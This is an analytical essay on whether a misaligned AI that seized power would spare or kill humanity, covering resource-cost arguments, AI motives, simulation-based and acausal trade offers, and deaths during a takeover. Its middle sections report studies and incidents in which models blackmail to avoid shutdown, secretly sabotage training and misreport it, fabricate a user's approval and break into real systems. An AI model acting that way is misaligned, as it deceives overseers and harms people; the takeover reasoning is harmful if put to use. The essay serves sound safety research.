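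This is less of a problem for something with very large resources. A billionth of the world economy's annual output is about $100,000, enough to pay someone to work on a problem full-time. An AI running a huge industrial expansion could assign a tiny fraction of its computing power to human survival. But it would have to do so before its industry made the Earth uninhabitable, when it might have much less to spare than it would later.

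Greenblatt thinks neglect of this kind is plausible but unlikely. He estimates around a 20% chance that a small motivation would fail for any of these reasons, including impatience and races.

### Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent AI building a Dyson sphere would need a reason to leave a gap for the Earth, because doing so would mean giving up a little of the Sun's energy. He was responding to some supporters of rapid AI development, who argue that superintelligent AIs will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He says that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had $170 billion but would not give you $77, which is the same fraction of his wealth as the Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output.

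He also rejects the idea that people could trade for the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, Freedonia and Sylvania each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade cuts Freedonia's work from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 hours to 45. But the law assumes that both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that Sylvania's labour is worth more to Freedonia than Sylvania's land. Similarly, an AI might get more from the Earth's sunlight than from anything people could make with it.

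One commenter objected that killing people has drawbacks too. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but the benefits would presumably be even smaller than the drawbacks. People would resist, and other AIs might stop trusting an AI that had attacked humans. Another commenter answered that sufficiently advanced nanotechnology would remove practically all the drawbacks of killing people. Resistance matters less after a takeover, when people have little power left. And if people die as a side effect of industry, the AI doesn't have to use any resources to kill them.

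Other commenters criticized the comparison with Arnault because he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so someone who predicted that such a rich man would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Arnault gives to causes he chooses, and that a particular stranger still shouldn't expect $77 from him. Yudkowsky notes that Arnault would run out of money before paying for three billion things at $77 each.

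People differ from a random stranger, though, because they already exist and are asking to keep something they have. An AI that expands across the Earth has to deal with them somehow, even if only by ignoring them. One commenter doubted that this would persuade a superintelligence, and imagined a future AI explaining that every earlier generation of AI would want its own Earth too. How much the AI would have to give up depends on the number of rival claims. If a million groups each had a claim to one part in 60 billion of the AI's resources, satisfying them all would use one part in 60,000. A billion such claims would take nearly 2%.

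Yudkowsky later explained that he meant the analogy only to show that a powerful mind will not give up even a small fraction of its wealth for a goal in which it has no interest. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but he would do so only if he wanted to. This is correct, and it is compatible with everything Christiano says about how much an AI would have to give up to keep humans alive. In terms of the decision rule, Yudkowsky is describing an AI for which H is zero, which would not give up any resources for this, however few. Christiano's argument is about AIs for which H is small but greater than zero, a case the essay doesn't address.

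### A slight concern need not mean a slight share

A more serious objection to Christiano and Greenblatt is that an AI could care a little about people and still use no resources to keep them alive. In a comment on the Redwood Research notes, one reader imagines valuing peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. Someone with those preferences would buy only peaches, rather than spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, unless they also wanted variety. An AI deciding what to do with each galaxy might likewise always prefer something else to preserving the Earth.

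The objection is powerful because the resources an AI would give up to keep humans alive are a tiny share of the total but a huge absolute amount. Ord estimates that about three galaxies pass out of reach each year, so a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, or at least 10 billion stars. If the AI's satisfaction rises in direct proportion to the resources it controls, it will wait a month for people only if it values their survival more than 10 billion stars. An AI that values them as much as a thousand stars will still let them die.

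Another commenter made a similar point about computing power. By a rough estimate, the material needed to keep one person comfortable for one second could instead do as much computing as all of today's computers would in 3 billion years. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible would need to value people very highly to give that up.

A larger universe increases what an AI like this loses by waiting but not the value it places on people, so it doesn't make human survival more likely. It would help only if the AI's concern for people grew with its wealth, or if extra resources mattered less to it the more it had. In the second case, an AI with 10 billion galaxies might not care much about another quarter of one.

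Greenblatt replied that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He defines a small amount of caring as a willingness to devote between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources to something, even after learning what else those resources could achieve. He agrees that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of matter might not be willing to do this, but people often are. He thinks that even fairly utilitarian people, who try to maximise total welfare, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

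A critic answered that people refuse to kill for a galaxy because they are bad at responding to differences in scale, and that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share this weakness. But a person can understand how large a galaxy is and still refuse, because they don't think other people's lives are theirs to trade. The example shows that a capable mind can have this concern, but it gives little indication of how often AI training would produce it.

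Greenblatt's definition also makes his conclusion easier to reach. If caring slightly means being willing to give up a billionth of one's resources, and sparing people takes less than that, then an AI that cares slightly about human survival will spare them, apart from the exceptions he lists. The small amount needed does not show that an AI with a faint liking for people would care in this sense.

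In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI does spend a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". That is more than the AI would lose through a month's delay, but they doubt it would help, because the AI's other preferences could distort this one and it can be interpreted in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might edit people to suit its own tastes, hold them forever to the moral values of the 2020s, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them.

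They offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions. Most are better evidence that people would lose a good future than that everyone would die. The fatal wish ends in extinction, and the paradise for worms might too, but in most of the other cases the AI uses enough resources to keep people in existence and then treats them in ways they would hate.

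## Would a misaligned AI care about humans at all?

Keeping people alive would take so little of an AI's resources that their survival may depend on whether it gives them any weight at all. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to spare people in about 85% of cases. One reader of the notes found his reasoning sensible but put the probability no higher than 10–15%. Both figures include outside motives, such as other civilisations rewarding the AI for sparing people. The reader put the chance that the AI would have picked up a concern for people in training at about 1%.

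People who disagree this widely often have different pictures of what an AI's motives would be like.

### Three pictures of an AI's motives

In the simplest picture, an AI pursues one goal without limit and gives people no weight unless the goal is about them. If it isn't, Soares's argument about indifference applies, and everyone dies once the AI's industry makes the Earth uninhabitable. A goal about people might not be much better. For example, an AI that wanted as many human smiles as possible would need human faces but would give no weight to the rest of people's lives.

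Christiano suspects that most minds lack simple and coherent preferences. People, for example, want hundreds of different things, many of them only slightly. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he writes that there are many plausible ways for an AI to care a little about the civilisation that created it and that it has dealt with. He could see the chance that an AI cares at least a little being as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

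Messy preferences alone don't make an AI likely to care about humans. Suppose an AI has 50 independent preferences. If each has a 5% chance of favouring living people, there is a 92% chance that at least one does, but if each has a 0.1% chance, that falls to 5%. The best reason to expect the higher chance for each preference is that developers build today's systems from human writing and then train them to help people, so people come up constantly in training.

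Language models suggest another possibility, that an AI's motives belong to the character it is playing. A model first learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people, including fictional villains, and is then trained to behave as one helpful assistant. A change in its training or circumstances may bring out a different character. People's survival would depend on which character was in control after the takeover. A kind one might use considerable resources to spare everyone, while a hostile one might kill people even if this wasted resources.

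### Soares's two replies

Soares says that giving an AI even slight concern for people is nearly as difficult as aligning it fully. He means concern that lasts as the AI becomes far more intelligent and thinks through what it wants. He does not deny that an AI might show some concern at first.

A commenter on his post explained why it might not. While an AI's abilities are limited, satisfying a preference for "something about humans" may involve keeping humans alive and well. A superintelligence would find the best possible way to satisfy the same preference, which might not involve living humans. For example, an AI that likes receiving grateful messages can get them today only by helping people, but a more capable AI could write billions to itself.

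This is a good objection to relying on preferences for things that people happen to supply. But reflection doesn't remove every preference with an accidental origin. Parents who learn that evolution made them love their children usually go on loving them. Sparing people also requires much less than full alignment, since an AI could be wrong about nearly everything else humans value and still spare them. Soares's best answer would be that getting an AI to care about actual people at all is hard, and that making it care more is comparatively easy.

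The reader of Greenblatt's notes adds that a takeover is evidence against concern. Getting an AI to care about humans for their own sake would require a lot to go right, and if it did, the AI probably wouldn't take over. This argument is persuasive about strong concern but less so about faint concern, because an AI would have to care about humans much more to give up ruling the world than to spare them after taking over. Greenblatt gives a 30% chance that an AI would put more than a thousandth of its total weight on human survival.

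To illustrate faint concern for humans, the reader imagines an AI that loses one point for killing a person, gains 10 points if people get a star, and gains 1,000 if it uses the star itself. It would never give people a star, but killing all 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it could gain from 8 million stars. The reader concludes that such an AI would slow its expansion to keep people alive. But galaxies pass out of reach so quickly that a delay of little more than half an hour would lose it 8 million stars. This AI might put people in a shelter, but it wouldn't delay its expansion by a month to save them.

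Soares also replies that an AI that cared a tiny bit about something rather like humans, which he considers moderately likely, might build an improved version of them and dispose of the originals. He compares this to people who set out to preserve the environment and end up changing it deeply, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals.

A misaligned AI that liked some things about humans might still want to change them, as dog breeders turned the descendants of wolves into pugs. Wolves still exist, partly because some people value them as they are. Whether humans would survive similarly depends on whether the AI valued particular people or only a type of creature. Parents don't want to exchange their child for a better-behaved one, but an AI that liked humans in general might see nothing wrong with replacing people with others it preferred. If it replaced everyone, this would be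 extinction under Greenblatt's definition, even if the Earth were full of humanlike beings.

Soares told commenters that he had not thought deeply about what exactly would happen to people, because he cares more about who shapes the rest of the universe. He gives a low probability to people surviving but being confined to the solar system. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about distant galaxies, so anyone who predicts that everyone will die needs good reasons for that particular claim.

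### Measured preferences over human lives

Experiments on language models give some idea of which picture fits existing systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose one. They asked each question in both orders and then looked for scores that would explain the answers. They assumed that the score of each outcome varies around an average μ with a spread σ, so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

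P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives 50% when the averages are equal, and approaches 100% as the average for *x* pulls ahead.

Scores explained the larger models' answers well, which they could not have done if those answers had been random or contradictory. When the researchers sampled groups of three outcomes, the largest models had circular preferences (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*) in fewer than 1% of the groups.

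The researchers compared lives by fitting the formula U(N) = a ln N + b to the scores for saving N people of a given kind. GPT-4o's scores implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. They also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans.

These results support the picture of many partial preferences, including an uneven concern for people. Because the formula is logarithmic, each doubling of the number of people adds the same amount of value. If the formula held for all of humanity, which is a big extrapolation, increasing the number of people saved from one to 8 million would add 70% as much value as increasing it from one to 8 billion. An AI with such preferences would have a strong reason to prevent extinction but a much weaker one to prevent near-extinction.

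Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force and more opposed to future changes in their values. This opposition would make a misaligned AI harder to correct, but it would also help preserve any concern it had for people.

All these preferences come from answers to hypothetical questions. The exchange rates compare people with other people and with AIs, but not with the galaxies that an expanding AI might want. The researchers suspect that large models have similar preferences because they learn from overlapping text. A future system that learned mostly by trial and error could have very different preferences.

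### Characters that turn hostile

The main evidence that a model's character can turn hostile comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as code with security flaws, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

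*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links the effect to patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to misaligned characters. One pattern, the "toxic persona", had an especially strong influence. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmless examples reversed the effect, even when they were unrelated to good behaviour.

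In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such characters in four models whose weights anyone can download. By strengthening single patterns inside well-behaved models, they got misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

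This is evidence that systems that learn from human writing have latent hostility. It is weaker evidence for extinction, because a villain who wants to dominate people needs some of them alive. An AI that consistently played such a role might instead cause what Cappelen and colleagues call a loss of autonomy.

A hostile AI might not act consistently, though. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, report that the misalignment is broad but uneven, so a model may behave much worse on some questions than on others. Taking over the world would require a long and varied plan, which an AI that is hostile only some of the time might not complete. Researchers in these experiments also produced the hostility deliberately and could easily undo it, whereas nobody would be able to retrain an AI that had already taken over.

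### Disobedience in simulated workplaces

Models sometimes act against their instructions without any harmful fine-tuning. In 2025, researchers reported that in invented scenarios, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since reported substantial progress in preventing this. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with new scenarios, including one set in an AI laboratory.

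In that scenario, a research team plans to train away a model's internal representations of introspection. The AI agent working on the project has objected that the model would no longer be able to say that it withdraws consent, but the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the training did not remove those representations, and reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions.

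Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid it once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 runs, but told the team.

The agents in this scenario seem to have been protecting another AI, but a scenario about fraud had human victims. In it, a company founder hid a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped him in one run, but in another it reported him to a lawyer and warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. So an AI can disobey its user partly out of concern for other people. This weakens the argument that an AI willing to take over must not care about humans at all.

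Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for situations that would produce failures, so their percentages don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary work. In 12 of its 20 runs in the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro also produced text saying that it might be in a test. None of the agents had to choose between human lives and a strong competing goal.

### Harm in pursuit of a task

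Some real incidents in 2026 look more like indifference. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the exercises and left the models connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

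Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, and found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers separate tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations.

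Milder versions occur in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a case in which the model needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation of the user giving it. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, always to complete a user's task, and found no overtly malicious actions. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the earlier incidents had made it less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for the next version.

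Mythos 5 cared somewhat about harm, since clear evidence of real harm stopped it, but its concern was too weak to make it examine the evidence fairly. This is a problem for Christiano's argument, because a faint concern for people might fail in the same way after a takeover. An AI eager to expand could persuade itself that humans would cope with the heat, or that crude digital copies of them were just as good.

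The incidents are a limited guide to that situation. Anthropic had switched off some of its usual safeguards, the exercises called for hacking, and nobody's life was at stake. A more capable AI might also be better at telling a simulation from the real world.

Models that recognise tests may also behave differently in them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity, awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

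An AI that had taken over would no longer need to impress the people testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists, as a limitation of its assessment, the possibility that models' tendencies will change suddenly as they grow.

### Motives to harm people

An AI might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Christiano points out that when so few resources are at stake, a tiny preference against people could be as decisive as a tiny preference for them. He thinks several unusual preferences, including a dislike of humans, are together more likely to cause human extinction than complete indifference is.

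Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to have an active motive to kill people. He estimates that, given a takeover, such motives add about an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction. They could come from training, in which people are so prominent that an AI might acquire some odd preference about what happens to them. They could also come from extortion, in which the AI, or someone paying it, threatens people to influence a third party who cares about them. Greenblatt is unsure why anyone would bother to harm a powerless group, and expects threats would tend to lead to fates worse than death.

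He also doubts that an odd preference from training would last, because an AI that reflected on it would probably end up wanting something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive. If reflection can remove a grudge against eight billion particular people, it might also turn affection for them into a general taste for humanlike beings, which would lead to Soares's facsimile. Greenblatt's 85% is therefore easier to defend if much of it comes from outside payment.

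The critic who compared AI takeovers to airliner accidents thinks such arguments assume too much rationality. In the critic's view, current AIs that defy people have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or consciously malicious character. A future AI might run a physics experiment that overturned its understanding of the world, and then try to kill everyone despite great harm to itself. Calculations about lost galaxies would not help predict what such an AI would do.

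Emergent misalignment gives this view some support, but the security incidents of 2026 do not fit it well. Anthropic found distorted reasoning in pursuit of a task, but no malice. A badly disordered AI would also struggle to carry out a takeover.

After an AI took over, however, it could break down and no one would be able to stop it. If the chance of a murderous breakdown were 0.1% a year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one over the 300 years that Greenblatt's definition of extinction allows would be 26%. An AI that foresaw this risk would have its own reasons to guard against it, since a breakdown could ruin everything else it wanted.

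## Could others pay an AI to spare humans?

An AI that placed no value on people might still keep them alive if somebody rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt's 85% estimate in his notes for Redwood Research relies partly on this possibility. The reward could be small, but the harder problem is finding someone who could provide it and whom the AI would believe.

### Trade with living people

People could try to trade their work for survival. Comparative advantage would not protect them if the AI could get more from their land than from their work. Suppose a person's work is worth one unit a day to the AI, while the land and power needed to feed that person would yield 50 units if the AI used them to run machines. A landowner could live on rent, but after a takeover people would own only what the AI let them keep.

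In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful. Lab-grown meat may change that. He expects an AI to replace people in the same way, perhaps with drones that don't have to be paid.

A commenter objected that people might also be useful to the AI for science. But researchers rarely need a whole population, so an AI that spared people only for this reason might keep a few thousand, leaving humanity nearly extinct.

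### Selling people to aliens

An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet aliens, or AIs that aliens have built. If some of them valued human survival, the AI could sell people to them. Soares considers such a sale plausible, but in his version the AI kills everyone, stores their brain states, and sells those.

The AI might have to wait tens of millions of years for a buyer. Dávid Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because otherwise they would already have conquered the Earth. An AI that discounted the future by even 0.001% a year would give such a distant sale practically no weight. A patient AI might care about the sale, but would have little reason to look after living people for so long if the buyers would accept recordings. It could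 scan everyone and then take the Earth apart without much delay.

Aliens would also need unusual preferences to pay for humanity's survival. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argues that general kindness would not be enough, and that the aliens would have to regret humanity's absence in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. Soares adds that some aliens might want humans for purposes the humans would hate.

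### An AI that suspects a test

Other proposals do not require the AI to meet anyone. Matolcsi traces one of them to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom later discussed it under the name "anthropic capture". It works like this:

1. In some possible worlds, humanity aligns its AI and spreads across space.
2. People there spend a little of their wealth on simulating civilisations that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
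3. If a simulated AI spares its humans, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms them, it gets at most a computer to run on.
4. An AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it spares people in case it is.

The AI would have to commit itself before it became clever enough to find out whether its world was real. Matolcsi wants it to rewrite its own code so that it will leave people free on Earth for at least a billion years, even if it later concludes that its world is real. It could then conquer the rest of the universe. He would give it the full ten planets only if it left people physically alive, and two if it kept them only as uploads.

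The ten planets are a placeholder, since an AI that delayed its expansion could lose far more than one planet. Let *c* be the share of its universe that the AI gives up by sparing people, *s* the probability that it is in such a simulation, and *r* the reward, as a share of the simulators' universe. If the two universes are the same size and the AI simply wants as many resources as possible, it does better by sparing people when

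s × r > (1 − s) × c

The table shows the smallest reward that would be enough if *c* is one part in ten billion, roughly the loss from a six-month delay. Its last column adapts a calculation by Matolcsi in which the survivors divide the universe equally among eight billion people and some donate their shares.

| Chance that the AI is in such a simulation | Smallest sufficient reward | Donors needed |
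|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 part in 10 billion | 1 |
| 10% | 1 part in 1.1 billion | 8 |
| 1% | 1 part in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | The whole universe | Everyone |

Running more simulations would raise the share of AIs that are in simulations, but it would not reduce the total the survivors must spend. Suppose humanity succeeds in 10% of worlds and an AI takes over in the rest. If each successful world runs one simulation, 10% of the AIs in this position are in simulations. If each runs a thousand, 99% are, but the thousand simulated AIs have to share the same budget, so each gets a thousandth as much.

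Soares made a similar point in the discussion of Matolcsi's post. He thinks the number of simulations doesn't matter, and that the proposal is really an offer of payment from worlds where people survive. Matolcsi largely agrees, but would still run many simulations in case the first AI to take over reasons less carefully and is swayed more by a 99% chance of being in a simulation.

He also hopes a future AI will read his post and take the offer more seriously. Turchin (2021) had already written directly to an unfriendly AI in *Message to Any Future AI*, telling it that exterminating humanity was not in its interest.

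### Trade without contact

Without the simulations, the proposal is a case of acausal trade, cooperation between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other but can predict each other. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might take over one Earth while humans keep control of another. The humans work out what kinds of AI might have taken over their Earth, and make paperclips for those that would have spared people. The AI predicts this and spares the humans on its Earth. The other Earth might be in another quantum branch, since on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch.

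In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says that the arguments for this sort of cooperation are quite strong when it requires so little. He also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent's decision to help others is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are deciding to help too. Soares replies that this has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

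Matolcsi was responding to a 2022 essay in which Soares argued that decision theory does not guarantee humanity a good outcome. He says an AI that is good at such bargains will cooperate only if it gets more of what it wants. On his account, people can't get half the universe by offering less than half in return, or by offering resources that the AI would first have to give them. Soares also thinks a capable AI would ignore threats to punish its simulated copies, and he sees no particular reason why simulators would reward kindness to humans.

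Matolcsi accepts the points about payment, but they don't apply to his offer to give an AI ten planets, from worlds where humanity has already succeeded, in exchange for one. He also rejects threats. He thinks simulators descended from a species that nearly died this way would have an obvious motive to reward kindness.

### Can the survivors afford it?

Soares doubts that there are enough surviving worlds to pay. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival may think that nearly all quantum branches end the same way, without knowing which way, rather than that humanity survives in 20% of them. If survival depended on 75 coincidences, each as likely as a coin toss, Soares calculates that the survivors could hardly buy a single star for humanity in the other branches with everything they owned. At the cost assumed in the table, 34 such coincidences would rule out the deal even if the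 survivors spent their whole universe, and 14 would rule it out if they spent only a millionth of it.

Greenblatt replied that small accidents matter more than this. For example, chance determines whether a particular AI safety researcher is ever born. If that person's work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, surviving branches cannot be nearly as rare as Soares's figure implies. This is a good argument against his figure of 75 coin tosses, but it doesn't show that the trade would work, because if only one branch in ten billion survived, the survivors would have to give up everything they had. Greenblatt himself calls that "rough from a trade perspective".

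Soares said he had meant the 75 coin tosses as the threshold for buying a star, not as an estimate. He agreed that changing that many chance events 50 years ago could very likely have saved humanity. But the earlier two branches separate, the fewer people they have in common. Survivors in distant branches would have less reason to care about us in particular, and many more doomed populations to choose from.

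Greenblatt therefore suggests a wider insurance pool that includes other species. In his example, three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing to an AI, and each agrees to save the others if it wins. A species then dies only if all three planets lose, so its risk falls from 50% to 12.5%. He supposes that evolved life controls about 1% of all resources and would spend a millionth of that on saving others. That is one part in 100 million of all resources, a hundred times the cost assumed in the table.

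Soares compares humanity to a smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour trying to join a cancer insurance pool. More competent species would see that humanity was a bad risk and that they were subsidising it. Greenblatt answers that even a future smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, and that humanity does not yet know whether it is one of the competent species. That makes the pool attractive to us, but the other species must also be willing to ignore what they later learn about their own chances. The pool also loses its value if alignment is so hard that nearly every species fails.

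### Rival claims and AIs that ignore the offer

The survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi admits that someone who wants only the greatest total welfare should refuse to give up ten planets to save one. He would make the trade because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and his proposal requires only a small minority to feel the same way.

However, nobody today can force those survivors to keep Matolcsi's promise. One commenter compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. If an AI thought there was a 50% chance that the survivors would break the promise, the amount promised would have to be about twice as large.

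Other AIs might bid against humans for the Earth. Soares imagines an AI in another branch offering two planets' worth of paperclips in return for one planet's worth of staples. Matolcsi expects people to outbid such rivals, since few others have any special attachment to the Earth. Another commenter suggests that an AI that had conquered the universe could run its own simulations to persuade its younger self that it gains more by being ruthless. Matolcsi replies that the conquering AI would also have to match humanity's offers, and that an AI that values all planets equally would not give up several to gain one.

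The AI might also refuse to consider the offer. Matolcsi notes that some people are shrewd at politics and deception but would never act on an argument about simulations. An AI that cared only about its own surroundings would not want paperclips in another branch, though it might still want a reward if it was in a simulation. Greenblatt argues that the AI would have to begin protecting people during or soon after its takeover, when it might still be bad at predicting distant civilisations. If its decision did not depend on whether those civilisations would pay, they would have no reason to pay.

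### How likely people think this is

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls payment from outside a plausible motive. Even a tiny fraction of civilisations could be enough if each spent a reasonable amount, but he is unsure how the simulation arguments work out, and the AI would have to care about at least one of these forms of payment. Others have given separate figures for particular routes:

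| Who | What might happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, replying to Soares | Insurance schemes make a difference | 35%, or 20% if Soares is right about the overall risk |
| A commenter on Matolcsi's post | Insurance saves humanity to a substantial extent, if nothing cheaper does | 30% |
| The same commenter | Something like evidential cooperation saves humanity | 15% |
| A reader of Greenblatt's notes | Trade with human branches gives the AI a reason to spare people | 1% |
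| The same reader | Trade with aliens, with or without contact, gives it a reason | 5–10% |

The reader's 1% rests on Soares's argument that surviving human branches are too sparse to pay much. After Matolcsi proposed a bet and they continued the argument in private, Soares conceded that he had been wrong to claim that simulators could not distinguish the AIs that really exist from the vast number that merely might.

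He still thinks the simulations are an unnecessary complication, because aliens who wanted to save people could openly buy them from the AI. He expects such sales to lead to strange futures more often than pleasant ones. When people ask him what they should expect to experience after an AI takeover, his main answer is "oblivion".

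## How many people would die in the struggle for control

Offers from distant civilisations could influence only an AI that had time to consider them. An AI still fighting for control would have more immediate reasons to kill or spare people. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt therefore separates deaths during a takeover from deaths caused by the industry an AI builds afterwards. He thinks an AI that cared very slightly about people could spare most of them from the deaths caused by industry, but that this concern probably wouldn't prevent many deaths during the takeover.

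A small change to the earlier decision rule shows why. Suppose an AI has a probability *p* of winning if it spares people, and killing large numbers of them would raise that to *p* + Δ. If winning is worth V to the AI, and it values those people's lives at H, it does better by sparing them when

pV + H > (p + Δ)V

which simplifies to H/V > Δ. If killing raised the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, the AI would hold back only if it gave those lives a weight of more than one in a hundred. That is 600 million times the weight that would make it accept a month's delay.

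Δ depends on how capable the AI is. If the AI needed people to run its power stations and chip factories, killing them would hurt it and might provoke an attack it could not survive, so Δ could be negative. Once robots could do that work, killing people might help the AI a great deal for as long as armies and rival developers could still stop it. If the AI were so far ahead that it would win anyway, it would gain almost nothing by killing people, though it could do so with little effort.

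By contrast, the danger of deaths from industrial expansion only rises as an indifferent AI becomes more capable, because it can build more industry and produce more waste heat.

### Reasons to kill and reasons to hold back

One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thinks that by far the most plausible route to extinction is an AI killing people to make its takeover easier. The commenter argues that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would face the risk that people might launch missiles, sabotage its machines or build a competing AI. Killing everyone would make the rest of its plan simpler and more predictable. Christiano similarly worries that weaker AIs might find it hard to be sure people were no threat without killing them. These AIs might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

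Greenblatt points out that coups kill surprisingly few people. Keeping deaths low is often the best strategy for the plotters, and he thinks the same applies to AI. Commenters objected that plotters want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not need one. Greenblatt replied that the rulers of a country whose wealth is mostly minerals need very few of its citizens. Another commenter answered that those rulers still have to sell the minerals, and mass murder brings sanctions. Sanctions would not deter an AI that could do without human trade.

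The comparison with coups works best for the early part of a takeover. An AI that depended on human soldiers, engineers or customers could lose their support if it massacred people. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. Once that period ended, the AI would no longer have this reason to limit killing.

By then, however, it might not gain much from killing either. Greenblatt's example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which an AI builds up power gradually and kills people at the end. He argues that killing people that late hardly affected the AI's chances, and that doing it earlier would only have made the outcome less certain and risked a stronger response. He also asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30%. It might not if the 30% included most of those who could organise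 resistance.

He puts the chance that industrial expansion causes extinction at 15%. If it doesn't, he guesses that the takeover itself kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. The 25% averages very different cases, since he thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody.

### Wars between AIs and failed attempts

Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. The industrial race described earlier is one form of that conflict. Open war would put people in more danger than the race, because seizing the land and energy they depend on might decide which AI won. An AI that valued human lives one hundredth as much as winning, which is a lot by the standards of this debate, would still sacrifice them to raise its chance of winning by two percentage points.

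People might also become targets. If one AI relied on human workers or armies, its enemies would have a reason to attack them, though that AI would also have a reason to defend them.

Rivalry could also make AIs attempt a takeover too early. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that a misaligned AI becomes more willing to try a risky plan if another AI might seize control first. It might then act while it is still weak enough that killing people would help it, even if waiting a few more months would let it win without needing to kill. Dung's scenario, in which rival AIs protect humanity by obstructing one another, works only if none of them expects to gain by striking first.

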